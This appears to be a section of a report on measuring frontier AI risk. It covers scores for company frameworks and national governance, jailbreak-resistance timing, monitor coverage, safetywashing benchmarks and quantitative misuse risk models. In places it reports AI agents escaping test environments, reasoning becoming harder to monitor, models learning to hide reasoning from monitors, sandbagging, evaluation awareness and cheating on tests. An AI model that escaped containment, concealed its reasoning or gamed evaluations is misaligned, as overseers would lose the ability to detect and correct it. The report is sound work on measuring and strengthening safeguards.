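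On each criterion, a framework scores 0% if it does not mention the subject, 25% if it covers the subject partly and with little detail, and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Phrases such as "may consider" earn less than firm commitments. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's decisions. Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves. Anthropic's 34%, for example, is the average of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%.

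| Company | Overall score | Risk treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 8% |
| Naver | 10% | 8% |
| Cohere | 8% | 12% |

The median score is 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting commitments that others have already made.

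Companies with the same overall score can differ widely in specific areas. xAI and NVIDIA both score 16%, but NVIDIA scores almost three times as high on risk treatment. Containment scores range from 0% to 74%, and Amazon scores highest because it describes its security in detail. No company scores above 40% for protection against misuse, and the median for measures against loss of control is 6%. No company offers proof that its containment or misuse protection would meet its own thresholds.

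A framework score measures what a company has written down. Some companies may do more than they publish, and others do less. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying safety document, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. Stelling and colleagues also check whether a commitment exists but don't judge its quality, so a company can get credit for a danger threshold that is too high to detect any danger. They assume, but do not test, that better frameworks reduce risk.

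As a rough check, the 2026 containment failures don't support the idea that a higher score means fewer failures. The four developers whose agents escaped from test environments (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google) have the first, second, fourth and fifth highest scores. This doesn't mean that good frameworks cause escapes. These companies have some of the most capable agents, so they have more opportunities for an escape, and some of them disclosed their own incidents.

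Rankings also depend on what the assessor includes. Stelling and colleagues put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it considers more than the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

Changes in particular commitments may be more useful than the totals. xAI's February 2025 framework committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards, but the August version did not. Google DeepMind replaced a threshold that referred to AI research going twice as fast with a vaguer one about substantial acceleration. It also began to allow deployment decisions to take into account how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. If every company did that, each could justify a small increase in risk by pointing to the others.

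These changes may reflect learning, or the companies may have kept their internal practice the same. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because the companies did not explain the changes. Anthropic did explain its reasons in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The assessment had already closed, so the highest score in the table belongs to a framework that Anthropic has since replaced.

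### What governments have in place

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in Beijing, assesses how ready 24 countries are to require safeguards, check them and respond when they fail. Its researchers used public information to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. Based on the answers, they placed each country in one of five tiers, from S (highest) to D, on each of 22 indicators. They describe the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements".

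| Area | Ratings in the top two tiers | Least common arrangement in the area |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and oversight for AI governance (7 of 24 countries) |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Registering and auditing AI systems and detecting anomalies (6) |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
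| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting incidents and sharing near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Controls on deployment (5) |
| Accountability | 27% | Governing data, supply chains and open models (5) |

Countries are better at creating institutions than at using them to control AI systems. Sixteen of the 24 countries have stable arrangements for setting standards, but only five have them for restricting or withdrawing a dangerous system.

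The rules for the tiers require evidence of action, which makes them harder to satisfy with paperwork but also means that scores on some indicators could rise because more has gone wrong. To reach the second tier for deployment controls, a country must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, so a country whose developers had given it no reason to intervene could not qualify. Similarly, the second tier for incident reporting requires a record of official handling of an actual incident.

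An indicator's label can also be broader than its rules require. For example, a country can reach the top tier for "risk incident reporting and near-miss sharing" without covering near misses, if its officials have responded to incidents in public databases.

The World Internet Conference gives no overall country scores or rankings, and warns that an arrangement may exist even if it found no evidence of one. Neither it nor Stelling and colleagues offer evidence that better-rated organisations have fewer failures. Until someone tests that link, reviewers should treat both sets of scores as descriptions of preparation. The scores are most useful for identifying missing safeguards, because a country without a way to withdraw a system, for example, could not withdraw one in time.

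### How long safeguards hold against experts

The UK's AISI tests safeguards by having experts try to defeat them. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across a range of such requests. AISI measures how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak that makes the model comply at a high rate.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as long on the later system. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The underlying programme involved two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025),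 but the 40-fold figure comes from only two systems, so it doesn't establish a trend.

The starting point was very low. If the first jailbreak took ten minutes, one that took 40 times as long would still take under seven hours, or about one working day for an expert. That would deter many casual users, but probably not a group that expected to spend months preparing an attack. AISI's experts also found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

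The improvement in safeguards is also narrow. Xander Davies says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team needed about five hours to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful categories on the same model. Applying the biological figure to cyberattacks could therefore overstate the time needed to defeat the safeguards by a factor of thirty.

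A longer search also matters less if attackers can use the result for a long time. Suppose a skilled attacker is always looking for a jailbreak, and the developer closes each one some time after the attacker finds it. The share of time with an open jailbreak is

closing time / (finding time + closing time)

| Time to find a jailbreak | Developer closes it after 6 days | Developer closes it after 6 hours |
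|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99.9% | 97% |
| 6 hours 40 minutes | 96% | 47% |

In this simplified example, making jailbreaks take 40 times as long to find achieves little unless the developer also fixes them quickly. Quick fixes matter even more when an attacker publishes a jailbreak, because others can then use it without having to search for one.

Another weakness of this measure is that the time needed to find a jailbreak will fall if testers become more skilled or get better tools, even if the safeguard hasn't changed. Testers can correct for this by also trying the same methods on an older model. If they run out of time without finding a jailbreak, the reviewer should record the result as, for example, "more than 40 hours", and not as proof that none exists.

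### Monitoring, containment and response time

For safeguards that watch a system, a reviewer needs to know both how much activity the monitor covers and how much bad behaviour it catches there. If a monitor covers 60% of agents' activity and catches 95% of the violations it could see, it catches 57% overall:

0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57

Improving the monitor until it catches 99% of the violations in the activity it covers would raise the share of all violations caught only to 59%, while extending coverage from 60% to 90% of activity would raise it to about 86%. The calculation assumes that violations are equally common everywhere. If they are more common in the unmonitored 40%, the real figure is lower. OpenAI's monitors of reasoning, for example, did not cover the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

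Containment needs to be tested separately from monitoring, because a monitor can report an escape without preventing it. The simplest measure is the share of realistic exercises in which an agent stays within its limits. Only Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents describe substantive outside checks on whether containment meets the required standard, and Stelling and colleagues give each company just 25% for them.

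Response time runs from the start of a violation until staff have stopped it. It includes the time to notice, decide and act, which reviewers should record separately. In the Hugging Face breach, eight days passed between the break-in and OpenAI's security alert, and staff began shutting down the tests on the day of the alert. Nearly all the delay before the shutdown began was therefore in noticing, so an earlier alert would have helped much more than a faster emergency switch.

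The governance assessments contain little information about response speed. Stelling and colleagues credit NVIDIA with regular safety drills, but a commitment to hold drills is not evidence of how fast staff respond in them. The World Internet Conference finds that around 40% of countries have stable arrangements for emergency response and learning from incidents, but a country could meet the conference's criteria with a plan that takes weeks to carry out.

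Some monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Their usefulness depends on monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from what the model writes. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of one 2026 model became harder to monitor. Measuring only whether a monitor is installed would miss this kind of decline, because a change in the model can make an unchanged monitor less effective.

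Suppose a monitor with 100% coverage catches 90% of violations by one model but only 70% by its successor. If the old model committed 100 violations a month and the new one commits 120, missed violations rise from 10 to 36 while alerts fall from 90 to 84. A company could mistake the drop in alerts for better behaviour.

Testers can check whether a drop in alerts reflects better behaviour or worse detection by planting violations again for every new model. They should also check whether the developer has trained the model to produce fewer alerts, since this could teach it to reveal less in its reasoning instead of behaving better.

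### The 2024 safetywashing study

A developer can also measure safety with benchmarks, for instance on honesty or ethics. Many such scores were rising in 2024, and *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a paper from researchers at the Center for AI Safety, examined whether the models were becoming safer or just more capable. Its title refers to the practice of presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

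The study first calculated a single capability score for each model. It put results from 12 general tests, such as mathematics and medical questions, on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results that varies most between models. For the 26 chat models in the study, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation across the 12 tests.

They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, it is

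correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. If two neighbours out of five models swap places, the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Ren and colleagues express this as 90%. They arranged every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
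|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The average correlation between pairs of capability tests was 67.5%, so the first three benchmarks behaved much like additional capability tests. Anyone who used them to track safety would have reported progress whenever developers trained more capable models. The negative correlations are more worrying, because they mean that more capable models tended to do worse on sycophancy and on conduct in the games.

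Small differences in a test can change its result. One version of a social bias benchmark had a correlation of −37.3%, while another, which its creators intended only as a comparison, had a correlation of 76.8%. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting the second version as a measure of safety.

A high correlation with capabilities means that a benchmark's score adds little to what capability tests already measure. The benchmark may still be relevant to harm, since a model that makes fewer mistakes may cause fewer accidents. The correlation could also arise because the companies that train the strongest models do the most safety training. This is probably not the whole explanation for TruthfulQA, because the correlation was still 69.7% among base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chat assistants.

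A low correlation between a safety benchmark and capability does not guarantee that the benchmark is good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues make the same point, and recommend that creators of safety benchmarks publish this correlation.

The figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, but reviewers can repeat the method on current ones. In later work, experts took five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse and ten minutes to break its safeguards against other harms. The model's general capability cannot explain that difference. Davies attributes the improvement in safeguards to developers' effort and investment. The effort experts need to break safeguards is therefore a better measure of progress on them than a benchmark that improves whenever models become more capable.

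Evaluation awareness adds a problem that the 2024 method can't solve. If stronger models are better at recognising tests, their behaviour scores may rise for that reason alone. A correlation between these scores and capability would then indicate a problem, but not whether the models had become more careful or better at recognising tests.

### The average and the weakest link

A person who wants to misuse AI can choose which model to use. Suppose five equally capable models are available, four of which block 99% of harmful requests while the fifth blocks 50%. The average is 89%, but someone who knows about the fifth model can use it and have only half of their harmful requests blocked. If the other four models improve to 99.9%, the average rises to 90%, but this person can still use the fifth model just as easily.

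Different harms call for different summaries. For accidents among ordinary users, an average weighted by use is appropriate, because most people don't look for the least safe product. For deliberate misuse, the weakest safeguard on a sufficiently capable model matters most. For loss of control, one failure at any developer may be enough, so the reviewer needs the chance of at least one. If four developers each have a 1% yearly chance of a serious failure and a fifth has a 10% chance, and the failures are independent, the total is

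1 − 0.99^4 × 0.90 ≈ 13.5%

Eliminating the risk at all four careful developers would lower the overall risk only to 10%, whereas reducing the fifth developer's risk to 1% would lower it to 4.9%.

Data on safeguards can omit the companies with the weakest ones. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised to publish frameworks but had not. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one. If these eight companies counted as zero, the median score would fall from 18% to 10.5%. A zero would mean only that no document exists, but leaving these companies out makes the industry look better prepared than it is.

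Misuse is even harder to prevent with models whose weights are published, because users can remove the safeguards. A strong filter on a company's own service therefore protects against misuse only until a model with published weights reaches the same dangerous capability. If that takes nine months, the filter gives at most nine months to strengthen other defences, such as screening DNA orders or repairing software. This interval is itself a useful indicator, and reviewers should measure it separately for each dangerous capability.

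Judging safeguards by the least protected model can be too pessimistic. Some attackers use whichever product they already know, and a badly protected model may be too weak to help them, so strong safeguards on popular products can prevent a good deal of harm. A reviewer can allow for this by reporting the most capable model whose safeguards an expert can defeat within a fixed time, such as one working day, alongside the average across models. Models with published weights would usually count as defeated from the start. This measure combines capability and protection, and it gets worse when a strong model appears with weak safeguards, even if every other company improves its safeguards.

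### Why safeguards fail without warning

A safeguard that nobody has tried to break has the same record as one that works. Even a steady record of blocked requests can mislead, because most people who make harmful requests don't know a working jailbreak. Suppose a filter blocks 99.9% of 10,000 harmful requests a month. The next month, one skilled user finds a jailbreak and uses it for 20 of the 10,000 requests, all of which succeed. The block rate falls only to 99.7%, even though the person most likely to do harm now has full access.

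Layering safeguards makes a catastrophe less likely but also hides failures. Suppose a company faces ten serious attacks a year and has three independent safeguards, each of which stops 90% of the attacks that reach it.

| Safeguards still working | Attacks that get through | Chance of a year with no successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 99% |
| 2 | 1% | 90% |
| 1 | 10% | 35% |

Losing one safeguard makes a successful attack ten times as likely, yet nine years out of ten would still pass without an attack succeeding. After losing two safeguards, the company would still have no successful attacks in about a third of years. Similarly, operators at Texas City had repeatedly filled the tower above the range of its gauge before the start-up that killed people.

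Testing the whole system may not reveal the loss of a safeguard. A tester who makes 20 attempts against two working safeguards has an 82% chance of seeing every attempt fail, which is easy to mistake for full protection. It is better to test each safeguard with the others switched off, in a setting where a failure can do no harm. If a safeguard has stopped working, all 20 attempts against it would then succeed.

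Safeguard test results go out of date. A new model may write reasoning that an existing monitor cannot interpret, and a new product may give users a route that an existing filter doesn't cover. A reviewer should therefore publish each result with the date of the last test, the model and the access route. If the company has since changed the model or the access route, the safeguard is untested in the new setup.

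## Turning indicator values into risk estimates

Results about a model's capabilities and safeguards need to be read together, because a more dangerous model needs stronger safeguards. A key risk indicator measures the source of the danger, such as a model's score on a hacking benchmark. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, such as the share of attackers they stop. In a 2025 risk management framework for frontier AI by Campos and colleagues, a developer first states its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is willing to accept, and derives thresholds for both indicators from it. If the risk indicator passes its threshold, the control indicator must reach the matching threshold.

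AI companies already promise stronger safeguards for more capable models, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from SaferAI, argues that their frameworks set thresholds for capabilities and not for the risk itself. In aviation, by contrast, the American regulator requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. There is no agreed equivalent for AI. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* asks, for instance, whether a 10% increase in cybercrime because of AI should be enough to trigger action.

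### A worked example

This example concerns one kind of ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. All the numbers in it are invented.

expected damage = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 5% | $2 million | $100 million |
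| With AI that solves half of a hacking benchmark | 1,500 | 8% | $2.5 million | $300 million |

None of the three inputs even doubles, but together they triple the damage. Now suppose a safeguard keeps the AI from 80% of the attackers, who go back to working without it:

0.80 × $100 million + 0.20 × $300 million = $140 million

Multiplying the $300 million by 20% would be a mistake because it assumes that attackers who can't use AI give up. The result would be $60 million, which is less than the damage before AI existed.

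If the developer's risk tolerance is $50 million of added damage a year, the safeguard in this example is just good enough. AI adds $200 million without it, so it has to stop at least 75% of attackers:

(1 − 0.75) × $200 million = $50 million

The same calculation gives a required safeguard for each benchmark score:

| Benchmark score (risk indicator) | Damage AI adds without safeguards | Attackers the safeguard must stop (control indicator) |
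|---|---|---|
| 25% | $50 million | 0% |
| 50% | $200 million | 75% |
| 75% | $1 billion | 95% |

The risk indicator's threshold is therefore a score of 25%. If the developer accepted only a 10% increase in damage, or $10 million, the safeguard would have to stop 95% of attackers instead of 75% at a score of 50%. The developer would also have to divide its overall tolerance between this attack and every other way its model could cause harm.

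These results look more exact than they are. Suppose experts are 90% confident that each input for the AI case lies in the range below.

| Input | Central value | Range | Expected damage if only this input varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,500 | 750 to 3,000 | $150 million to $600 million |
| Chance of success | 8% | 6.4% to 10% | $240 million to $375 million |
| Damage per success | $2.5 million | $0.5 million to $12.5 million | $60 million to $1.5 billion |

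Most of the uncertainty in this estimate comes from damage per success. If the inputs are independent and log-normal, so that each is as likely to be too high by some factor as too low by the same factor, damage per success accounts for about 83% of the variance in the logarithm of the total. The chance of success, which a hacking benchmark informs more directly than any other input, accounts for less than 2%. Better records of the damage attacks cause would therefore narrow the estimate much more than better benchmarks would.

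Under the same assumptions, the 90% range for the total runs from about $50 million to $1.8 billion, and its average is about $530 million. Multiplying the central values gives only $300 million because it leaves out the small chance of very large values.

### The six steps

To replace invented numbers with defensible ones, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method gives 560 possible cyberattacks. Analysts drop the implausible ones and favour those that have been common or that AI is likely to change.
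2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate each factor without AI, using statistics and past cases, and have a specialist review the result.
4. Choose an indicator for each factor. SaferAI uses benchmarks because anyone can run them cheaply on a new model, while uplift trials go out of date quickly and incident reports are too scarce.
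5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Simulate the total from the experts' answers.

In the fifth step, analysts show the experts about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, the experts assume it is the hardest one the AI can solve more than nine times out of ten. They then give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They first answer alone, then discuss and revise their answers. Analysts can then estimate the values between the tasks, which lets them convert a new model's benchmark score directly into a risk estimate.

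The simulation in the sixth step uses the Monte Carlo method. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and combines the values into a total, then repeats this many times. Because all the values in a total come from the same expert, an expert who is pessimistic about every factor produces some very high totals.

The result is a distribution for average yearly damage. It shows how uncertain the experts are about that average, but not how much damage varies from year to year. This is a serious limitation for estimating catastrophic risk, because an average of $1 billion a year could mean steady losses or a $100 billion disaster once a century. SaferAI acknowledges that the method probably underestimates total losses when they are heavy-tailed, and recommends modelling extreme losses separately.

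SaferAI tested the review in the third step by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities in a model before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging evidence that a specialist can spot bad baseline figures, but the test involved only one reviewer and did not cover the estimates of what AI adds.

### What a Cybench score means for malware

Before modelling whole attacks, SaferAI tried to connect a benchmark score to a single probability. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to successfully create and deploy malware inside a large company. The experts considered five of the 40 hacking puzzles in Cybench, a benchmark that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle. The times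 for those five ranged from seven minutes to five and a half hours.

Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. With the models available at the time of the workshop, the experts estimated 30–35%. With a model that could solve nearly all of Cybench, they estimated 40–65%.

Only seven experts answered every question, and the organisers excluded two who had misunderstood, which left five. They worked in two groups. For the second-hardest puzzle, the three experts in one group settled on 55–60%, and the two in the other settled on 33%. If nothing else changed, expected damage would more than double using the first group's figures and rise by about a third using the second's.

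The group with higher estimates reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The group with lower estimates replied that each puzzle is an isolated problem, while real malware involves many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. Both groups had the same information about the puzzles, so a more precise Cybench score would not have settled the argument. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind won't help, and recommend tests closer to real attacks, such as uplift trials.

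Some experts also felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because they saw the puzzles in order of difficulty. The way the workshop presented the questions may therefore explain part of the apparent relation between scores and risk.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies all six steps to nine scenarios. These range from payment fraud against a company by an amateur to the theft of secrets by a state, and include ransomware and attacks on power companies. The risk models use Cybench and BountyBench, which consists of 40 real software vulnerabilities that people were rewarded for finding. The best scores at the time were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

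The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Those nine estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Even that required 50 estimates from each expert, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty.

For the other eight scenarios, the team told a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security specialists. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values. Jackson and colleagues report that specialists at their workshop had mixed views of this approach. A substitute for human experts would be valuable because people who understand both AI and a particular danger are rare and expensive to consult, but some participants worried that researchers had not validated the approach well enough.

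In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available at the time increased expected damage. The largest relative increase was in the phishing scenario, in which an amateur criminal uses deceptive emails to get into a company's accounts. The estimates were much higher still for AI that could reliably solve every benchmark task. None of the four main factors consistently explained the increases, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

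The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where expected damage fell. The simulated experts thought unreliable AI tools might hinder attackers, which is possible, but the decrease also has a statistical cause. Suppose an attack usually does $1 million of damage but occasionally does far more, so the average is $2 million. A simulated expert who raises the usual figure to $1.2 million but gives a narrow, symmetrical range around it lowers the average to $1.2 million. Expected damage in the model then falls by 40%, even though the simulated expert expected the typical attack to do more damage. Murray and colleagues found narrow ranges of this kind in both scenarios.

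Risk estimates can depend heavily on which experts make them. In the ransomware scenario that both human experts and experts simulated by a language model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Human experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times larger, and nobody knows whose estimates are closer to the truth.

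The human experts also disagreed with one another, especially about quantities and the hardest tasks. The average of their simulated totals was higher than at least three-quarters of those totals, so a minority of very high values determined much of the average. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third of its baseline value with AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

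Experts who are far from the group's view have reason to give wider ranges. Murray and colleagues measured, for each expert, the correlation between the width of their ranges and their distance from the group's view. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts' ranges had little to do with how far they were from the group.

Across the nine models, the four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total, unlike in the worked example. But language models supplied the estimates for at least eight of the nine models, and their estimates differed from each other less than people's did, so this result may understate how much uncertainty comes from quantities.

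The models also leave out the control indicator. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI, because determined attackers could get around most safeguards at the time. They also assume that defenders do not improve their protection. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets access. A reviewer could estimate this chance from experts' safeguard tests, but would still have to convert a result such as five hours to find a jailbreak into a share of attackers stopped.

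Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. Their estimates for "current" AI are also out of date, since they describe the systems of 2025.

### Forecasts that depend on a capability

Researchers can ask a panel to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and how that chance would change if AI reached a certain level, instead of modelling every step. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters gave such estimates for a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The question concerned 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

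Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters about the laboratory trial with novices. They also asked how different results in a repeat of that trial would change the risk of an outbreak in 2028. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2025) ran a small survey about worms, programs that spread between computers on their own. The table gives median answers.

| If this happened | The chance of this outcome | Would change |
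|---|---|---|
| AI gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | A human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | From 0.3% to 1.5% a year |
| 25% of novices with AI completed the trial's core tasks, against 5% without it | A human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | From 0.3% to 0.7% |
| 50% of participants completed the core tasks | The same outbreak | From 0.3% to 1.3% |
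| A quarter of moderately skilled attackers could build elite hacking tools | A worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 | To about three times the original estimate |

The second row links a fivefold uplift for novices to only about twice the risk. This is reasonable, because the outbreaks in question include laboratory accidents and attacks by experts, which novices' skills would not affect. If the risk from novices is a share s of the total and grows fivefold while the rest stays the same, the figures imply

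1 + 4s = 0.7 / 0.3

s ≈ 0.33

The panel's medians are therefore what we would expect if about a third of the original risk came from people like the novices. Forecasters who disagree with the result can say whether they think that share is too high or too low.

The forecasters disagreed much more about the level of risk than the medians suggest. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, a 200-fold difference. The panel may help a reviewer judge how much a trial result should change the risk estimate, but it will be much less useful for judging whether the risk is below a fixed limit.

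A conditional forecast also doesn't isolate the effect of the capability. In a world where AI matches top virologists by 2028, AI has probably advanced in other ways too, some of them useful for defence. The panel's 1.5% may reflect those changes as well, so it doesn't show how much risk a developer would remove by blocking that one capability.

### How accurate the panels have been

None of these catastrophe forecasts for 2028 has resolved, and a single year without a catastrophe will be little evidence about probabilities this small. Researchers also can't score a conditional forecast until its condition comes true.

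The laboratory trial is a rare check on related predictions. The table shows each group's median forecast of the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks. Biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the two groups shown.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
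| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters' estimates of the success rates were much closer than the virologists', and Parry and colleagues suggest that forecasting skill may help more than knowledge of the subject. But a risk model that multiplies a baseline by uplift depends on the ratio, and the virologists' median estimates of the ratio were closer. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so neither result justifies leaving one kind of expert out of a panel.

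When 65 of the forecasters learned the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their views moved closer together. Most also lowered their forecasts for later trials. They expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

Parry and colleagues note that AI's benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected in the near term, while AI helped novices less than expected. These two errors may partly cancel out when a panel forecasts risk without conditions. A conditional forecast assumes the capability, so only the error about its practical effect remains, and the estimate may be too high. However, one small trial of mid-2025 models is too little evidence to justify lowering every such forecast, especially since newer models give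 better laboratory advice.

### Separate steps or one overall estimate

A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* doubts that dividing an attack into steps improves the risk estimate. The commenter would instead tell experts everything known about a model and ask them directly for the yearly risk, since they may know much more about the model than its benchmark scores.

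There is something to this objection. Experts who estimate a whole outcome can allow for methods of attack that nobody has listed, while SaferAI's models omit them. Errors in separate steps also multiply. If experts overestimate each of ten factors by 20%, the total will be about six times too high:

1.2^10 ≈ 6.2

But a direct estimate gives a reviewer little to examine. If one expert says $100 million and another says $1 billion, they may disagree about how many criminals will use AI, how often those criminals will succeed or how much each attack will cost. The malware workshop traced its experts' disagreement to whether hacking puzzles resemble real attacks, a question researchers can investigate. It makes sense to collect both kinds of estimate and look for the cause when they differ greatly.

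A model is more reliable for comparing options than for deciding whether risk is below a fixed limit. If damage per success in the worked example were five times higher in every case, the safeguard would still remove 80% of the damage that AI adds. But at a benchmark score of 50%, AI would add $1 billion in damage instead of $200 million. The safeguard would then have to stop 95% of attackers instead of 75% to meet the same $50 million tolerance.

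If poor elicitation or sandbagging lowers a model's scores, all the estimates based on them will be too low, and adding more scenarios would not correct the error. SaferAI expects that including this possibility would influence the results more than any other input.

The main weakness is that nobody has observed how often attacks succeed at different benchmark scores. The baselines in the cyber models draw on records of real attacks, but the figures for AI's effect are estimates by people or language models.

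Analysts can start to replace judgement with evidence by publishing predictions before the results are known. SaferAI plans to do this for cyber uplift trials. One of its models predicts that ransomware groups will each carry out many more attacks once AI can solve nearly all of BountyBench, an increase large enough for security companies to notice. If AI reaches that level and attacks don't increase, the model needs revising. An increase would be weaker evidence for the model, because criminals' methods and companies' defences also change as AI improves.

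Reviewers who publish such an estimate should label each input as an observed frequency, a trial result or a judgement. They should also show how the total changes when each judgement is set to either end of its range, because a safeguard requirement that holds only at the central values is not a safe basis for releasing a model.

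## Choosing a set of indicators and deciding when to act

A risk model needs only the indicators used in its formula. A periodic review has to cover several kinds of catastrophe, so reviewers need a panel, which is a fixed set of indicators that they read together at each review.

The panel should include at least one indicator for each link in the chain from investment to catastrophe, because danger can grow at one link while the others stay the same. It should also be short. If each indicator gives a false alarm in 10% of calm years, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm from ten indicators in a calm year is

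1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

With thirty indicators it is 96%.

The panel below has ten indicators. The estimate of how far models with published weights trail the best models comes from *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay by computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Nobody has measured how long before a catastrophe any of these indicators would move, so the lead times are rough judgements.

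| Link | Indicator | Latest value | Who measures it | Likely lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Cost of developing the most advanced models | Growing about 3.5-fold a year | Bengio and colleagues report it | Years |
| Capability | 50% time horizon on software tasks | About a working week, doubling every 3.6 months | METR | Months to two years |
| Capability | Novices' uplift in a laboratory | 1.42 times (0.74 to 2.62), with 2025 models | Hong and colleagues | A year or more |
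| Tendency | Rate of cheating on tests | GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of the public models tested by June 2026 | METR | Weeks to months |
| Access | Time until open-weight models match the best | A few months at most | Estimate in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay | The same few months |
| Safeguard failure | Time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | Several hours | AI Security Institute | Days to months |
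| Safeguard failure | Delay between a violation and an alert | Eight days in the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI, afterwards | Hours to days |
| Near miss | Developers whose agents escaped test environments | Four in 2026 | The developers disclose it | Unknown |
| Harm | Incidents per unit of use | 0.20 in 2025, with 2023 set to 1 | Trout and colleagues | None for the harms it counts |
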